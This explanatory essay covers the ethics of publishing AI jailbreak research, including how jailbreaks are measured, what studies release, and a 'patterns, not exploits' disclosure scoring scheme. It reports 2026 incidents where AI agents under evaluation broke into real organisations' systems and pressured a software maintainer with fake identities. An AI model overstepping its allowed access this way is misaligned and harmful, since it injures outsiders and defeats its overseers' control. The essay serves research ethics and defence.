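# Avoiding harm and withholding exploits: the ethics of publishing AI jailbreak research

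## What jailbreak researchers find and what they can release

Jailbreak research is the study of ways to make an AI model give help that its developer wanted it to refuse. Most of it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or using a separate filter to screen users' requests and the model's answers. A prompt is the text or image a user gives the model, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

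A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so a person who has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each request. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, according to its *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*. They have become harder to find, at least for some models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The time also varied by subject, from about five hours for biological misuse to ten minutes for other harmful content.

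### Why testers attack the safeguards

Searching for jailbreaks is one part of red-teaming, which means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or do harm. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had "red teams" playing the part of the Soviet Union. The term then spread to computer security, and from there to AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for any systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. From 26 interviews, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues found in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that testers mainly type prompts, or have software write them, and look at the output.

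Asking a model for something dangerous and seeing it refuse tells a developer little about what happens when the person asking is determined. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured the difference for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They put 264 harmful requests to each of eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run), both as written and reworked with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the reworked ones. A developer who had run only the plain test would have thought its model was best defended against requests about violent crime, which drew unsafe answers just 1.56% of the time, the lowest rate among eleven kinds of harm. With jailbreaks, that rate rose to 16.67%, the largest increase of any category.

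Plain requests also hide differences between companies. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested the leading models of four developers in July 2026 for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Asked plainly about chemical weapons or explosives, every model refused almost every request. The team then tried 1,000 jailbreaks that a program had assembled at random from known components. It found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more by hand, the counts for the two weaker models went up to 385 and 231, and the other two still held. (Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subject areas. That is a narrower sense than AISI's, which requires success across a range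 of categories.)

A single working jailbreak proves that a model has a weakness, which is why Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe some red-teaming as a kind of "existence proof". Failed attempts, however many, cannot prove that a model has no weaknesses. Timm and colleagues, for example, tried only fixed prompts and left out methods that adjust to the model's replies, and they are explicit that passing their test does not make a model secure.

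Another reason to have people do this is that they can find harms nobody has listed yet. A benchmark scores a model only against categories its makers chose beforehand. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team explores new model abilities, such as persuasion, and works out what could go wrong before a test for it exists.

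### From test requests to a result

A jailbreak study starts with a set of harmful requests, which are hard to choose because they must be bad enough that a helpful answer is a real failure. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "harmful" requests about political activity from an earlier study, and judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate on requests like these is weak evidence about safety. To avoid this problem, Timm and colleagues had two outside specialists rate whether each of their 180 technical requests made scientific sense, how harmful it was, and whether it could be reworded to sound innocent. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 existing prompts and kept those that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely. Among these, they favoured prompts that most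 models had handled safely, so that the jailbreak would have a safeguard to defeat. Two reviewers picked the final 24 for each kind of harm.

Next, the researchers choose which models to test and which jailbreaks to use. Some studies introduce new jailbreaks, while others, including the MLCommons benchmark, take them from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The researchers then send the requests, ideally with and without the jailbreaks under the same settings, and save every answer.

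There are usually too many answers for people to read, so a second language model grades most of them and people check a sample. Timm and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if three automated checks found that it complied, addressed the request, and contained enough of the harmful content a full answer would have. On 600 answers that people had labelled, this grader wrongly reported a success in 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The MLCommons grader tended toward the opposite error, flagging 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and passing 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe. Maple and colleagues therefore warn against treating their percentages as precise. They also count an answer as unsafe if it endorses the harmful act, even when it contains nothing a criminal could use, so "success" means different things in the two studies.

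An answer graded safe can be hard to interpret. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons test gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The models may have detected the attack or misinterpreted the reworked request, or the grader may have misinterpreted the answers. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The attack success rate

Most studies summarize their grades as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak gets the harmful answer, as judged by a grader the study specifies. For example, if a researcher applies a jailbreak to 100 harmful requests, with one attempt each, and the grader finds a harmful answer in 12, the attack success rate is 12%.

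Suppose the researcher now tries each request ten times and counts it as broken if any attempt works. For simplicity, assume that every attempt has the same 12% chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in K attempts, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which here is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. The researcher can truthfully report having broken about 72 of the 100 requests, although the jailbreak is no better than before and still succeeded in only about 120 of the 1,000 attempts, or 12%.

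Chouldechova and colleagues note that published rates usually count requests in this second way, and that papers often leave the counting rule unclear. They cite a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported 89% for their own method with 392 answers allowed per request, and 31% for a rival with only one allowed.

The grader can also shift the reported success rate. If the true rate for single attempts is 12%, a grader that catches 90% of harmful answers but also flags 10% of harmless ones will report a rate of about 20%. Of 100 answers, it will catch about 11 of the 12 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 88. Real graders can disagree by much more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) graded one attack on three models in several ways. A crude grader, which counted any answer without a stock phrase of refusal as a success, gave a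 rate of 96.0%. A language model that also judged whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. When the team read the 50 final answers from one of the models, they found that 31 returned the request without answering it.

To understand what an attack success rate means, a reader needs the requests, the number of attempts and the grader, as well as some of the answers to be sure. Publishing more of these makes the claim easier to check, but an attacker would also want some of them.

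### What a study can release

Jailbreak research produces several kinds of results, and researchers can publish any of them without the rest. Microsoft's red team separates its own records in a similar way. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish the weakness in a system, the technique that exploits it, the procedure (the steps needed to reproduce the attack) and the impact.

| What a study can release | Who can use it for defence or checking | Who can use it for harm |
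|---|---|---|
| The statement that a weakness exists | Customers and regulators comparing models; the developer, who now knows to look | Anyone deciding which model to try |
| The explanation of the weakness | Developers, who can repair the cause, including in models nobody tested | A skilled attacker, who may be able to work back to a jailbreak |
| The method for making jailbreaks | Researchers repeating the test on newer models | Someone with time and some skill, who can make fresh prompts |
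| The prompts | Outsiders checking the reported rate; developers checking a repair | Anyone who can copy and paste |
| The attack code | Researchers rerunning the whole study cheaply | Anyone able to run a program, against many models and many times over |
| The model's harmful answers | Outsiders checking the grading; developers building filters | Anyone who wants the content, with no jailbreak needed |

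The table is only roughly ordered from safe to dangerous, since even the bare statement has some value to an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of reliably jailbreaking the two strongest models in FAR.AI's test at an estimated $14,000 or more, while Timm and colleagues put it at about $58 for Grok 4.5. They worry that a terrorist whom one model refuses could look for another, and a public ranking would make that search easier. The ranking also gives the developers at the bottom a reason to improve, which is its purpose.

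Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well than new ones, because developers block widely circulated attacks. In their experience, the underlying mechanism does carry over. If that is right, an explanation or a method can stay useful to a skilled attacker after the published prompts stop working, though an unskilled attacker would need the prompts themselves.

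Jailbreak research can quickly produce many harmful answers, which are easy to forget because they look like a by-product. The FAR.AI team collected ten answers from a jailbroken model to each of its 360 requests, or 3,600 before any filtering, to build marking guides for those requests. The team published two shortened transcripts and gave the unredacted versions privately to the developers concerned.

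That split between a public and a private version is common, but researchers vary widely in what they make public. Maple and colleagues published each model's overall grade, results pooled by kind of harm, the scoring rules and the grader's error rates. They withheld the prompts, the code and the identities of the jailbreaks, though authorised auditors and researchers can examine these under controlled conditions. At the other extreme, Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found one whose organisers had released a full set of 38,961 attacks.

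### Dual use and the two rules

Something is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Much knowledge is dual-use in a loose sense, but the problem is unusually direct in jailbreak research because the same few lines of text can be both the defender's test and the attacker's tool. A developer needs a working jailbreak prompt to check that a repair has succeeded, and a criminal can use the same prompt unchanged. How much this matters depends partly on whether the developer can still block the jailbreak. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block it for every user at once, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Maple and colleagues single out such models as a case where disclosure is especially risky.

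Two rules recur in discussions of what researchers should do about this. The first is to avoid harm by planning, running and publishing tests in ways that do not injure people or make it easier for others to injure them. The second is to publish the pattern rather than the exploit, which means describing in general terms what kind of weakness exists, why, and in which systems, while withholding any material that a reader could use without changes to defeat a safeguard.

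Both rules can conflict with open evaluation, in which outsiders can inspect, repeat and dispute a test's methods, materials and results. An outsider who doubts a reported rate of 96% will want to see the prompts and answers behind it.

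## What avoiding harm requires of a red-teaming study

"Do no harm" began as a rule for doctors, and people who apply it to research can mean three things. Under the strictest reading, a study must never cause harm. A looser reading allows harm as long as the study does more good. The third depends mainly on who bears the harm, and researchers must not impose serious harm on people who never accepted the risk.

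A jailbreak study can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a tester agrees to spend a week getting a model to write violent stories and sleeps badly afterwards, and the developer uses the results to repair a safeguard. The study fails only the strictest test. Now suppose the team publishes its prompts and a stalker uses one against a former partner. The study still passes the second test if publication did more good than harm overall, but it fails the third because the partner never consented.

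### From medical research to computer research

All three readings have roots in the Belmont Report of 1979, in which a US national commission set out principles for research on human subjects. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) still publishes it as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission traced the strictest reading to the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that a researcher should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. The commission replied that people can only avoid harm if they know what is harmful, and finding out may expose someone to risk. The same is true of AI safeguards, since a developer who never let anyone draw out a harmful answer wouldn't know which safeguards fail.

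The commission replaced it with two rules under a principle it called beneficence: do not harm, and maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. This is close to the second reading, but it is not enough for the benefits to outweigh the harms. Researchers must also limit risks to those the study needs, so an avoidable harm is wrong even in a study that does a great deal of good. The commission also warned that people use "small risk" ambiguously, for both the chance of a harm and its severity. A 10% chance that a tester sleeps badly and a one-in-a-million chance that a stranger dies are both "small" risks, but they call for different precautions.

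The third reading comes from another Belmont principle, respect for persons, under which research subjects should take part voluntarily and with adequate information. This is hard to extend to everyone a jailbreak study might hurt, because researchers can't identify the future victims of a published jailbreak, let alone ask their permission. Taken literally, the third reading would forbid any publication with the slightest chance of serious harm, and the same standard would forbid ordinary activities such as selling cars. A workable version needs a threshold for both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and reasonable people will disagree about where to set it.

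Belmont's last principle, justice, concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapted all three principles to computer research and added a fourth.

| Menlo principle | What researchers should do | In a jailbreak study |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Seek informed consent, and consider people the research affects without their taking part | Tell testers what material they will face and let them stop; keep strangers' accounts, data and systems out of the test |
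| Beneficence | Assess harms and benefits systematically, and reduce the harms | Use the least dangerous requests that still answer the question; decide early who will see the results |
| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | Avoid leaving the worst material to the worst-paid testers |
| Respect for law and public interest | Obey the law, be open about methods and results, and answer for the consequences | Check the law on harmful material and the developer's terms; explain what the team did and what it withheld |

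As Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) explain in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, the Menlo Report also extended ethical consideration to people whom research affects through data and live systems, even if they are not research subjects. University ethics boards in the US often have the capacity to check only how a study directly treats its subjects. A jailbreak study tests a model, so a board may find no human subjects and approve the study without considering who else it could affect. Kohno and colleagues describe a related failure, in which researchers submitted flawed code to open-source projects to see whether anyone would catch it. Neither the researchers nor their ethics board had recognised this as research on human subjects. The researchers withdrew their paper after the software and research communities objected.

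Menlo's fourth principle requires researchers to be open about their methods, but the same framework also requires them to reduce harm. A team that keeps its prompts private to reduce harm therefore partly compromises on openness. The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) says no checklist will settle such conflicts, because people disagree about both the values and how much weight to give them. Researchers also have a stake in the decision. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, a companion to the Menlo Report, point to the pressure to publish quickly, win tenure and satisfy funders. A researcher under that pressure has reason to overrate the benefits of publishing.

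### The people who write and read harmful material

The first people a jailbreak study can hurt are its own testers. Unlike social media moderators, who review disturbing material made by other people, red-teamers have to help make it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". The tester plays a malicious person, draws out a harmful answer, records how bad it is, and starts again. To find out whether a model will produce racist propaganda, for example, a tester may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist. Pendse and colleagues argue that playing this active part can cause moral injury, the guilt or shame of acting against one's own deeply held beliefs.

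Red-teamers have described guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress, in interviews with researchers and in the press. Pendse and colleagues rely mostly on comparisons with other settings to support the claim that active participation does special damage. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a simulated learner, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still measurable, when the learner communicated only by text.

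The text-only learner is the closest of these to a chatbot. But a brief stress response in a laboratory is much less serious than lasting injury, and writing a prompt is very different from killing someone. Pendse and colleagues also report that the red-teamers in a study by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, felt positive about their tasks. The evidence shows that some testers suffer, but it isn't enough to estimate reliably how many. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, call for research on the psychological effects because little is known about the work.

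Under the third reading of "do no harm", a tester's consent counts only if the tester gave it freely. The Belmont commission was wary of pressure from people in authority, and Gillespie and colleagues note that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. Confidentiality agreements may then stop them from raising concerns in public. Companies are also moving the work to outside contractors, often overseas, where labour protections are harder to enforce. This is a problem of justice as well as consent, because the people who read the worst material may have the least access to care afterwards.

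OpenAI's guidance on external red-teaming, as Pendse and colleagues describe it, recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Belmont's requirement to use human subjects only where necessary suggests also letting software write the prompts and grade the answers where it can. If nobody reads the answers, though, the study will miss mistakes like those Nguyen and colleagues caught by reading them. A team can reduce the amount each person reads, rotate the work and show the most graphic answers only to people who have agreed to see them.

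### Bystanders and live systems

A chatbot that only writes text can't break into a stranger's computer, so most jailbreak studies pose little danger to bystanders during testing. The danger is greater with an agent, a model that can take actions such as running programs or using websites. In 2026 several developers and testers found that agents had acted on real organisations during security evaluations. These evaluations measured hacking ability, not jailbreaks, but they are relevant because the models ran without some of the safeguards that a jailbreak would try to defeat.

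On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company found the problem in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. In the most serious incident, a model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose login details the model then took and used. In the third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

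AISI's case, made public in August, involved people as well as computers. The *Incident Report* covers one evaluation, which AISI ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who approved changes. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

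Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs and 0.004% of Anthropic's, but the two figures aren't comparable because AISI's runs all used one hard task with internet access deliberately switched on, while Anthropic searched a much larger and more varied set. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a jailbroken agent would do the same. Both sets of runs show that a test can affect outsiders, and more cases have come to light since. *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (Geo News, 2026) reports that, according to India's cybersecurity agency, models under test had read Indian organisations' confidential records. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that agents in another firm's evaluation had probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff in October 2026, but had not reached private data.

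AISI found no resulting harm, and the test exposed behaviour that developers can now work on, so the test may seem to satisfy the second reading of "do no harm". Belmont's rule about unnecessary risk is harder to satisfy. AISI was already using tighter network controls in all its other evaluations, and it concedes that it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. If it can keep the test realistic with those controls, as it now intends, the risk was avoidable. The test clearly fails the third reading, because the people and organisations the agents targeted had never agreed to take part.

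The National Academies point out that whether a test wronged someone is a separate question from how much to blame the testers. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that the head of Irregular, which ran those tests, blamed human error and time pressure. AISI had granted internet access on purpose but didn't expect agents to use it against people. Ignorance excuses Anthropic only in part, since the company itself says that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

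Telling an agent to stop may not be enough. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic later reviewed the AISI case and found it "very difficult" to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack, even after telling it that the developers it was dealing with were real. A team that jailbreaks agents should therefore limit what the agents can reach, give them invented accounts and data, and ensure that a person or an automated system can halt a run in progress.

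### People harmed by later misuse

A team can brief its testers and isolate its systems, but it loses control of a prompt once the prompt is public. The victims of later misuse are strangers to the researchers, who may never hear of the harm. Estimating how much misuse a publication adds is difficult, but the duty to consider it follows from the Menlo Report, which covers harm to people outside the study.

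Failure-First, a small research project on how AI systems fail, describes a less obvious way to cause harm. A company sees its model pass a benchmark, takes the result as proof of safety, and deploys the model in settings the benchmark didn't test. Withholding the attacks doesn't prevent this mistake, and may make it easier to make, because customers can't see what the test left out.

### One disclosure judged in two ways

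People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about disclosure. Kohno and colleagues compare judging a choice by its results (consequentialist ethics) with judging it by duties and rights (deontological ethics). In one of their cases, researchers find a security flaw in a wireless medical implant and must decide whether to tell patients. Nobody can repair the flaw because the manufacturer has gone out of business. Kohno and colleagues stipulate that no attacker will ever exploit it, even if everyone knows about it. But patients who hear of it might have the implant removed out of needless fear and lose its medical benefit.

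Suppose 10,000 people have the implant and 1% of them would have it removed after hearing the news. Disclosure then leads 100 patients to give up their treatment and prevents no attacks, because none were going to happen. A consequentialist who accepts these numbers will not disclose.

Patients have a right to decide whether to keep a device that is in their bodies. Researchers who stay silent because patients might choose badly make that decision for them. The Belmont commission held that withholding information a person needs for a considered judgment is disrespectful unless there are compelling reasons to withhold it. Someone who puts duties first will therefore tend to disclose, although they could argue that preventing a needless loss of treatment is a compelling reason not to.

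Stipulating that nobody will attack makes the conflict clear, but it also removes the main worry in jailbreak research. That worry returns if a clinic uses an open-weight model to answer patients' questions, the model's developer has closed, and a researcher has found a universal jailbreak that some people would use. The clinic still has a claim to know that the model is unsafe so that it can replace it. But it doesn't need the working prompts to make that decision, and releasing them would endanger others. The clinic's right to know is therefore a reason to publish the pattern, but it gives little support to publishing the exploit. For a consequentialist, the answer depends on whether the warning would protect more people than it would endanger by telling attackers where to look.

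Kohno and colleagues developed their cases partly for conference committees, whose members sometimes argue over a paper without realising that they are using different ethical theories. They also warn researchers against choosing a theory because it supports a decision they have already made. The warning matters for jailbreak research because a researcher who wants to publish can appeal to the public's right to know, and a company that wants to avoid bad press can appeal to the harm of disclosure.

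### When silence injures people

Saying nothing can hurt people, so it isn't automatically the right choice for a researcher in doubt. The Tuskegee study gives a strong reason to think so. US researchers observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men. They hadn't infected the men, but they injured them by keeping them from effective treatment long after it had become generally available.

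The 2026 incidents also show that silence can leave victims exposed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, and according to Geo News none of the affected Indian organisations had either. If the developers had said nothing, the victims would have had no reason to change stolen login details or close the gaps that let the models in.

These examples are only partly comparable to jailbreak research. The Tuskegee researchers had taken the men on as subjects, and the AI developers were reporting damage that their own models had done. Someone who finds a jailbreak in another company's model has neither kind of responsibility. The case against silence then depends on the chance that someone else will find the same weakness. If that chance is 5% a month, it reaches 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%, within a year, and a developer who doesn't know about the weakness may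 not fix it. The 5% is only an illustration, but the monthly chance would have to be close to zero for silence to be safe.

Failure-First defends adversarial research on similar grounds, arguing that inaction "carries its own moral weight". It counts 120 events in which AI governance failed to keep up with deployment, such as robot collisions that no rule required anyone to report. These events are weak support for publishing any particular jailbreak, because a gap in the rules doesn't show that disclosure would have prevented an injury. Failure-First also concedes that "the alternative is worse" is no substitute for an ethical framework.

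A critic can accept that staying silent sometimes lets people come to harm and still reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The trolley problem, from which Kohno and colleagues take their title, illustrates the difference. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless its operator diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Diverting it would save more lives, but the operator would be killing someone, and a person who thinks killing is worse than letting die may refuse. Bernard's rule against injuring one person to benefit others also puts avoiding harm ahead of helping. On this view, a researcher who publishes a working jailbreak gives criminals a tool, while one who stays silent leaves potential victims no worse off than if the research had never happened. The distinction also has a practical basis, since a person can avoid attacking anyone but cannot rescue everyone.

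The reply has force, but publishing isn't quite like diverting the trolley, because a criminal has to choose to misuse the jailbreak. The researcher contributes to the harm without inflicting it directly, which lessens their responsibility, though not by much when misuse is easy to foresee. A bigger weakness is that silence and publication aren't the only options. The researcher can usually tell the developer privately, which takes little effort and gives attackers nothing. Even someone who thinks causing harm is far worse than allowing it has no excuse for not doing so.

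The distinction between causing and allowing harm therefore gives researchers good reason to keep a working jailbreak from the public, but little reason to keep it from people who can repair the model. The distinction helps least when nobody can repair the system, as with the abandoned implant or an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A private report then leaves existing users as exposed as before, and a public warning also reaches attackers.

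## The difference between a pattern and an exploit

A public warning about a weak model can range from a statement that it is easy to jailbreak to a list of prompts that work. A locksmith who finds a fault in a popular padlock has similar choices. She can announce that the padlock has a weak spring, publish instructions for making a tool that opens it, or hand out the tool. Publishing the pattern without the exploit means announcing the weak spring and withholding the tool. It is less clear whether she should publish the instructions.

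### Three levels of detail

Failure-First's *The Evaluator's Dilemma* sets out three levels of detail and an audience for each. Structural findings describe what kind of weakness exists, how common it is and why it arises, and the project publishes them openly. Methodological details would let a competent reader build a working attack with some effort, and the project shares them with other testers and with companies that deploy the models. Operational details, such as tested prompts, are ready to use, and the project shares them only with the affected developers and regulators.

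Most of what a jailbreak study can release fits on this scale. A report that a weakness exists and an explanation of it are structural, the method for making jailbreaks is methodological, and the prompts and attack code are operational. A model's harmful answers have no obvious place on the scale, and they can be dangerous even when published without the jailbreak.

Methods, the middle level, are the hardest to classify. A method is more specific than a general account of a weakness, but a reader has to do some work to use it. Failure-First took three positions on methods within a week. On 18 March 2026 it wanted to share them only with evaluators and deployers until defences had caught up. The next day it recommended publishing the method behind a moderately risky finding and withholding only the prompts and settings. By 24 March it was willing to publish methods in peer-reviewed papers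 if developers had at least 30 days' notice. All three positions are consistent with "patterns, not exploits", so a researcher who adopts that slogan still has to decide how to handle methods.

### Failure-First's charter

According to Failure-First, most AI safety researchers follow unwritten norms about what to publish, which outsiders can't inspect or improve. The project's Research Ethics Charter, dated 19 March 2026, is an attempt to write the norms down. The first of its seven principles is to do no harm. Failure-First's *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* sums up the second as "We publish patterns, not exploits."

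Under the second principle, the project's papers and blog posts may describe a pattern, give statistics about it, name the broad families of models affected and explain what defenders should do. Prompts, tuned settings and code that automates attacks stay in a private repository. Before publishing a new weakness, the lead researcher must ask whether doing so would create a capability for harm that isn't already public. If it would, the researcher must judge whether defenders would gain more than attackers, and find the smallest disclosure that would still help defenders.

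The charter belongs to Failure-First and is not a standard of the field. Failure-First describes itself as a small project with limited outside review, and it gives itself 9 out of 21 on its own measure of independence. It also concedes that nobody independent has reviewed how it makes disclosure decisions. Its public statements partly conflict. In its disclosure policy, it promises to describe "what fails and why, not how to make it fail", and to keep operational details private. On the same page, it calls its datasets and tools open source, although the charter withholds attack prompts and attack-generating code. The charter is still useful to study because it is specific enough for a critic to find where the rule fails.

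Maple and colleagues, a much larger group working for the MLCommons consortium, have adopted a similar rule. They aim to support "scientific scrutiny without materially increasing offensive capability". They published how well broad families of jailbreaks worked but withheld reusable templates and the procedures for reworking requests, so most methodological detail stays secret. They did this partly to avoid harm and partly to stop developers from tuning models to pass the test.

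### How the D-Score works

Failure-First rates a finding from 0 to 3 on each of four factors to decide how much of it to release. It adds the ratings to get a Disclosure Risk Score, or D-Score.

| Factor | A rating of 0 means | A rating of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (S) | The publication contains only a general pattern | It contains prompts or settings that a reader can copy |
| Reproducibility (R) | Nobody could repeat the attack from the publication alone | Anyone with access to the model could repeat it |
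| Target scope (T) | The weakness affects no system in real use | It affects most or all systems of a kind |
| Lack of defence (D) | A tested defence is ready to use | No defence is known, and the weakness is built into how the system works |

The formula is S + R + T + D, so the total runs from 0 to 12. The total determines what the project should do:

- **0–3:** publish in full.
- **4–6:** publish the general finding and the method, and share prompts and settings only with evaluators who agree to keep them confidential.
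- **7–9:** tell the affected developers, standards bodies and regulators first, and publish only the pattern after a period for repairs.
- **10–12:** publish nothing in any form, keep an internal record, and reconsider if defences improve.

Failure-First works through several sums. The attacks themselves don't matter for seeing how the arithmetic behaves.

| Finding | S + R + T + D | Total | What the threshold requires | What the project does |
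|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders that look for stock phrases are unreliable | 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 | 2 | Publish in full | Publishes in full |
| A theoretical limit on how safe AI-controlled robots can be | 0 + 0 + 3 + 3 | 6 | Withhold operational details | Publishes in full |
| A fairly usable attack with a narrow target and a partial defence (hypothetical) | 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 | Withhold operational details | Not applicable |
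| A weakness in nearly all language models, explained well enough for an engineer to use | 2 + 2 + 3 + 2 | 9 | Tell developers first | Publishes the pattern, keeps the prompts |
| A weakness in AI-controlled robots that anyone could exploit | 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 | 10 | Publish nothing | Publishes the general version |

### Where the sums go wrong

The theoretical limit and the usable attack both score 6, though nobody can use the limit to attack anything. It gets all six points for applying to every such robot and having no remedy. Failure-First acknowledges the problem and publishes the result anyway. The scoring mistake does little damage here, since a theoretical result has no prompts to withhold. But if the project described the same limit in slightly more detail, raising specificity to 1 and the total to 7, it would have to consult developers and regulators before publishing.

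The fault comes from adding ratings that depend on each other. A weakness that affects every robot is a reason for secrecy only if the publication helps someone exploit it. Failure-First considered giving more weight to specificity and reproducibility. Doubling their weights would separate the two cases, leaving the theoretical limit at 6 and raising the usable attack to 10. Failure-First kept equal weights because unequal ones would require a theory of which factor matters most, and researchers could hide their preferences in them. But equal weighting is also a choice, and here it wrongly gives the theoretical limit and the usable attack the same score.

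Specificity and reproducibility also overlap. Failure-First rates a publication 2 for specificity if it includes enough method for an expert to reproduce the attack, which is already a judgment about reproducibility. Adding working prompts to a general description therefore usually raises both ratings, and can add four points in total (from 1 + 1 to 3 + 3). Target scope and lack of defence describe the weakness itself, so they stay the same however a team words its paper. If those two ratings add up to 4 or more, no version of the finding can score low enough for full publication, even one sentence with no usable detail.

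The two overlapping factors, specificity and reproducibility, receive different ratings in the finding that scores 10. Failure-First rates it 1 for specificity because the published version is only a general description. But it rates the finding 3 for reproducibility, which is supposed to measure how easily a non-expert could repeat the attack from the disclosed information. Together, the ratings mean that anyone could act on the general description. The threshold forbids publication in any form, yet the same report calls that description publishable because specificity contributes only one point, which ignores the other nine.

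The reproducibility score of 3 may describe the weakness rather than the published text. If a reader couldn't do much with the general version, its reproducibility might be 1 and its total 8. In that case, the project should have told developers and regulators first, but its thresholds would have allowed it to publish eventually. If 3 is the right score for the published text, the project should have published nothing or changed its thresholds.

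Two people can also score the same finding very differently. Failure-First calls for an independent ethics reviewer to score each finding alongside the researchers, who tend to underrate the risks of their own work. The two must discuss any factor on which they differ by more than 2 points. On a scale from 0 to 3, that happens only when one person gives 0 and the other gives 3. The researcher could give 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, which means full publication, and the reviewer 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, which means no publication. The rule would not require them to discuss the difference. Requiring a discussion whenever the totals fall in different bands would fix this.

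More seriously, none of the four factors measures how bad the resulting harm would be, so a jailbreak for insulting jokes and one for nerve-agent instructions can have the same D-Score. The score also leaves out whether the information is already public, though another group's publication is a reason to score a finding again. The project's *Should We Publish AI Attacks We Discover?* does include novelty, in a list of five factors that differs from the four in the scoring report. The D-Score alone can't estimate how much harm a publication adds, because severity and novelty are central to that estimate.

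Failure-First acknowledges the lack of evidence behind the thresholds. It has applied the score to only a handful of its own findings, hasn't measured whether different people give similar ratings, and doesn't know whether disclosures with high scores lead to more harm. It also designed the score to match what it was already doing, so agreement with its past decisions proves little. The score is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two colleagues who argue about whether a paper is "too dangerous" may find they agree on everything except whether a non-expert could follow the method, which they can test by asking a non-expert to try it under supervision.

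### The argument for the rule

Fixing the arithmetic wouldn't show that "patterns, not exploits" is a good rule. The case for it rests on four premises:

1. Attackers gain mainly from the details.
2. Defenders gain mainly from the pattern.
3. Attackers can't cheaply rebuild the details from the pattern.
4. People who need the details for repairs or checking can get them privately.

If all four premises hold, publishing the pattern gives defenders most of what they need and gives attackers little, and defenders can get the rest through private sharing. Premises 2 and 4 concern how much secrecy hinders developers and outside evaluators. Premises 1 and 3 determine whether secrecy keeps anything from attackers. If premise 1 is false, the published pattern gives attackers most of what they want. If premise 3 is false, they can soon produce the rest themselves.

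### Do attackers gain mainly from the details?

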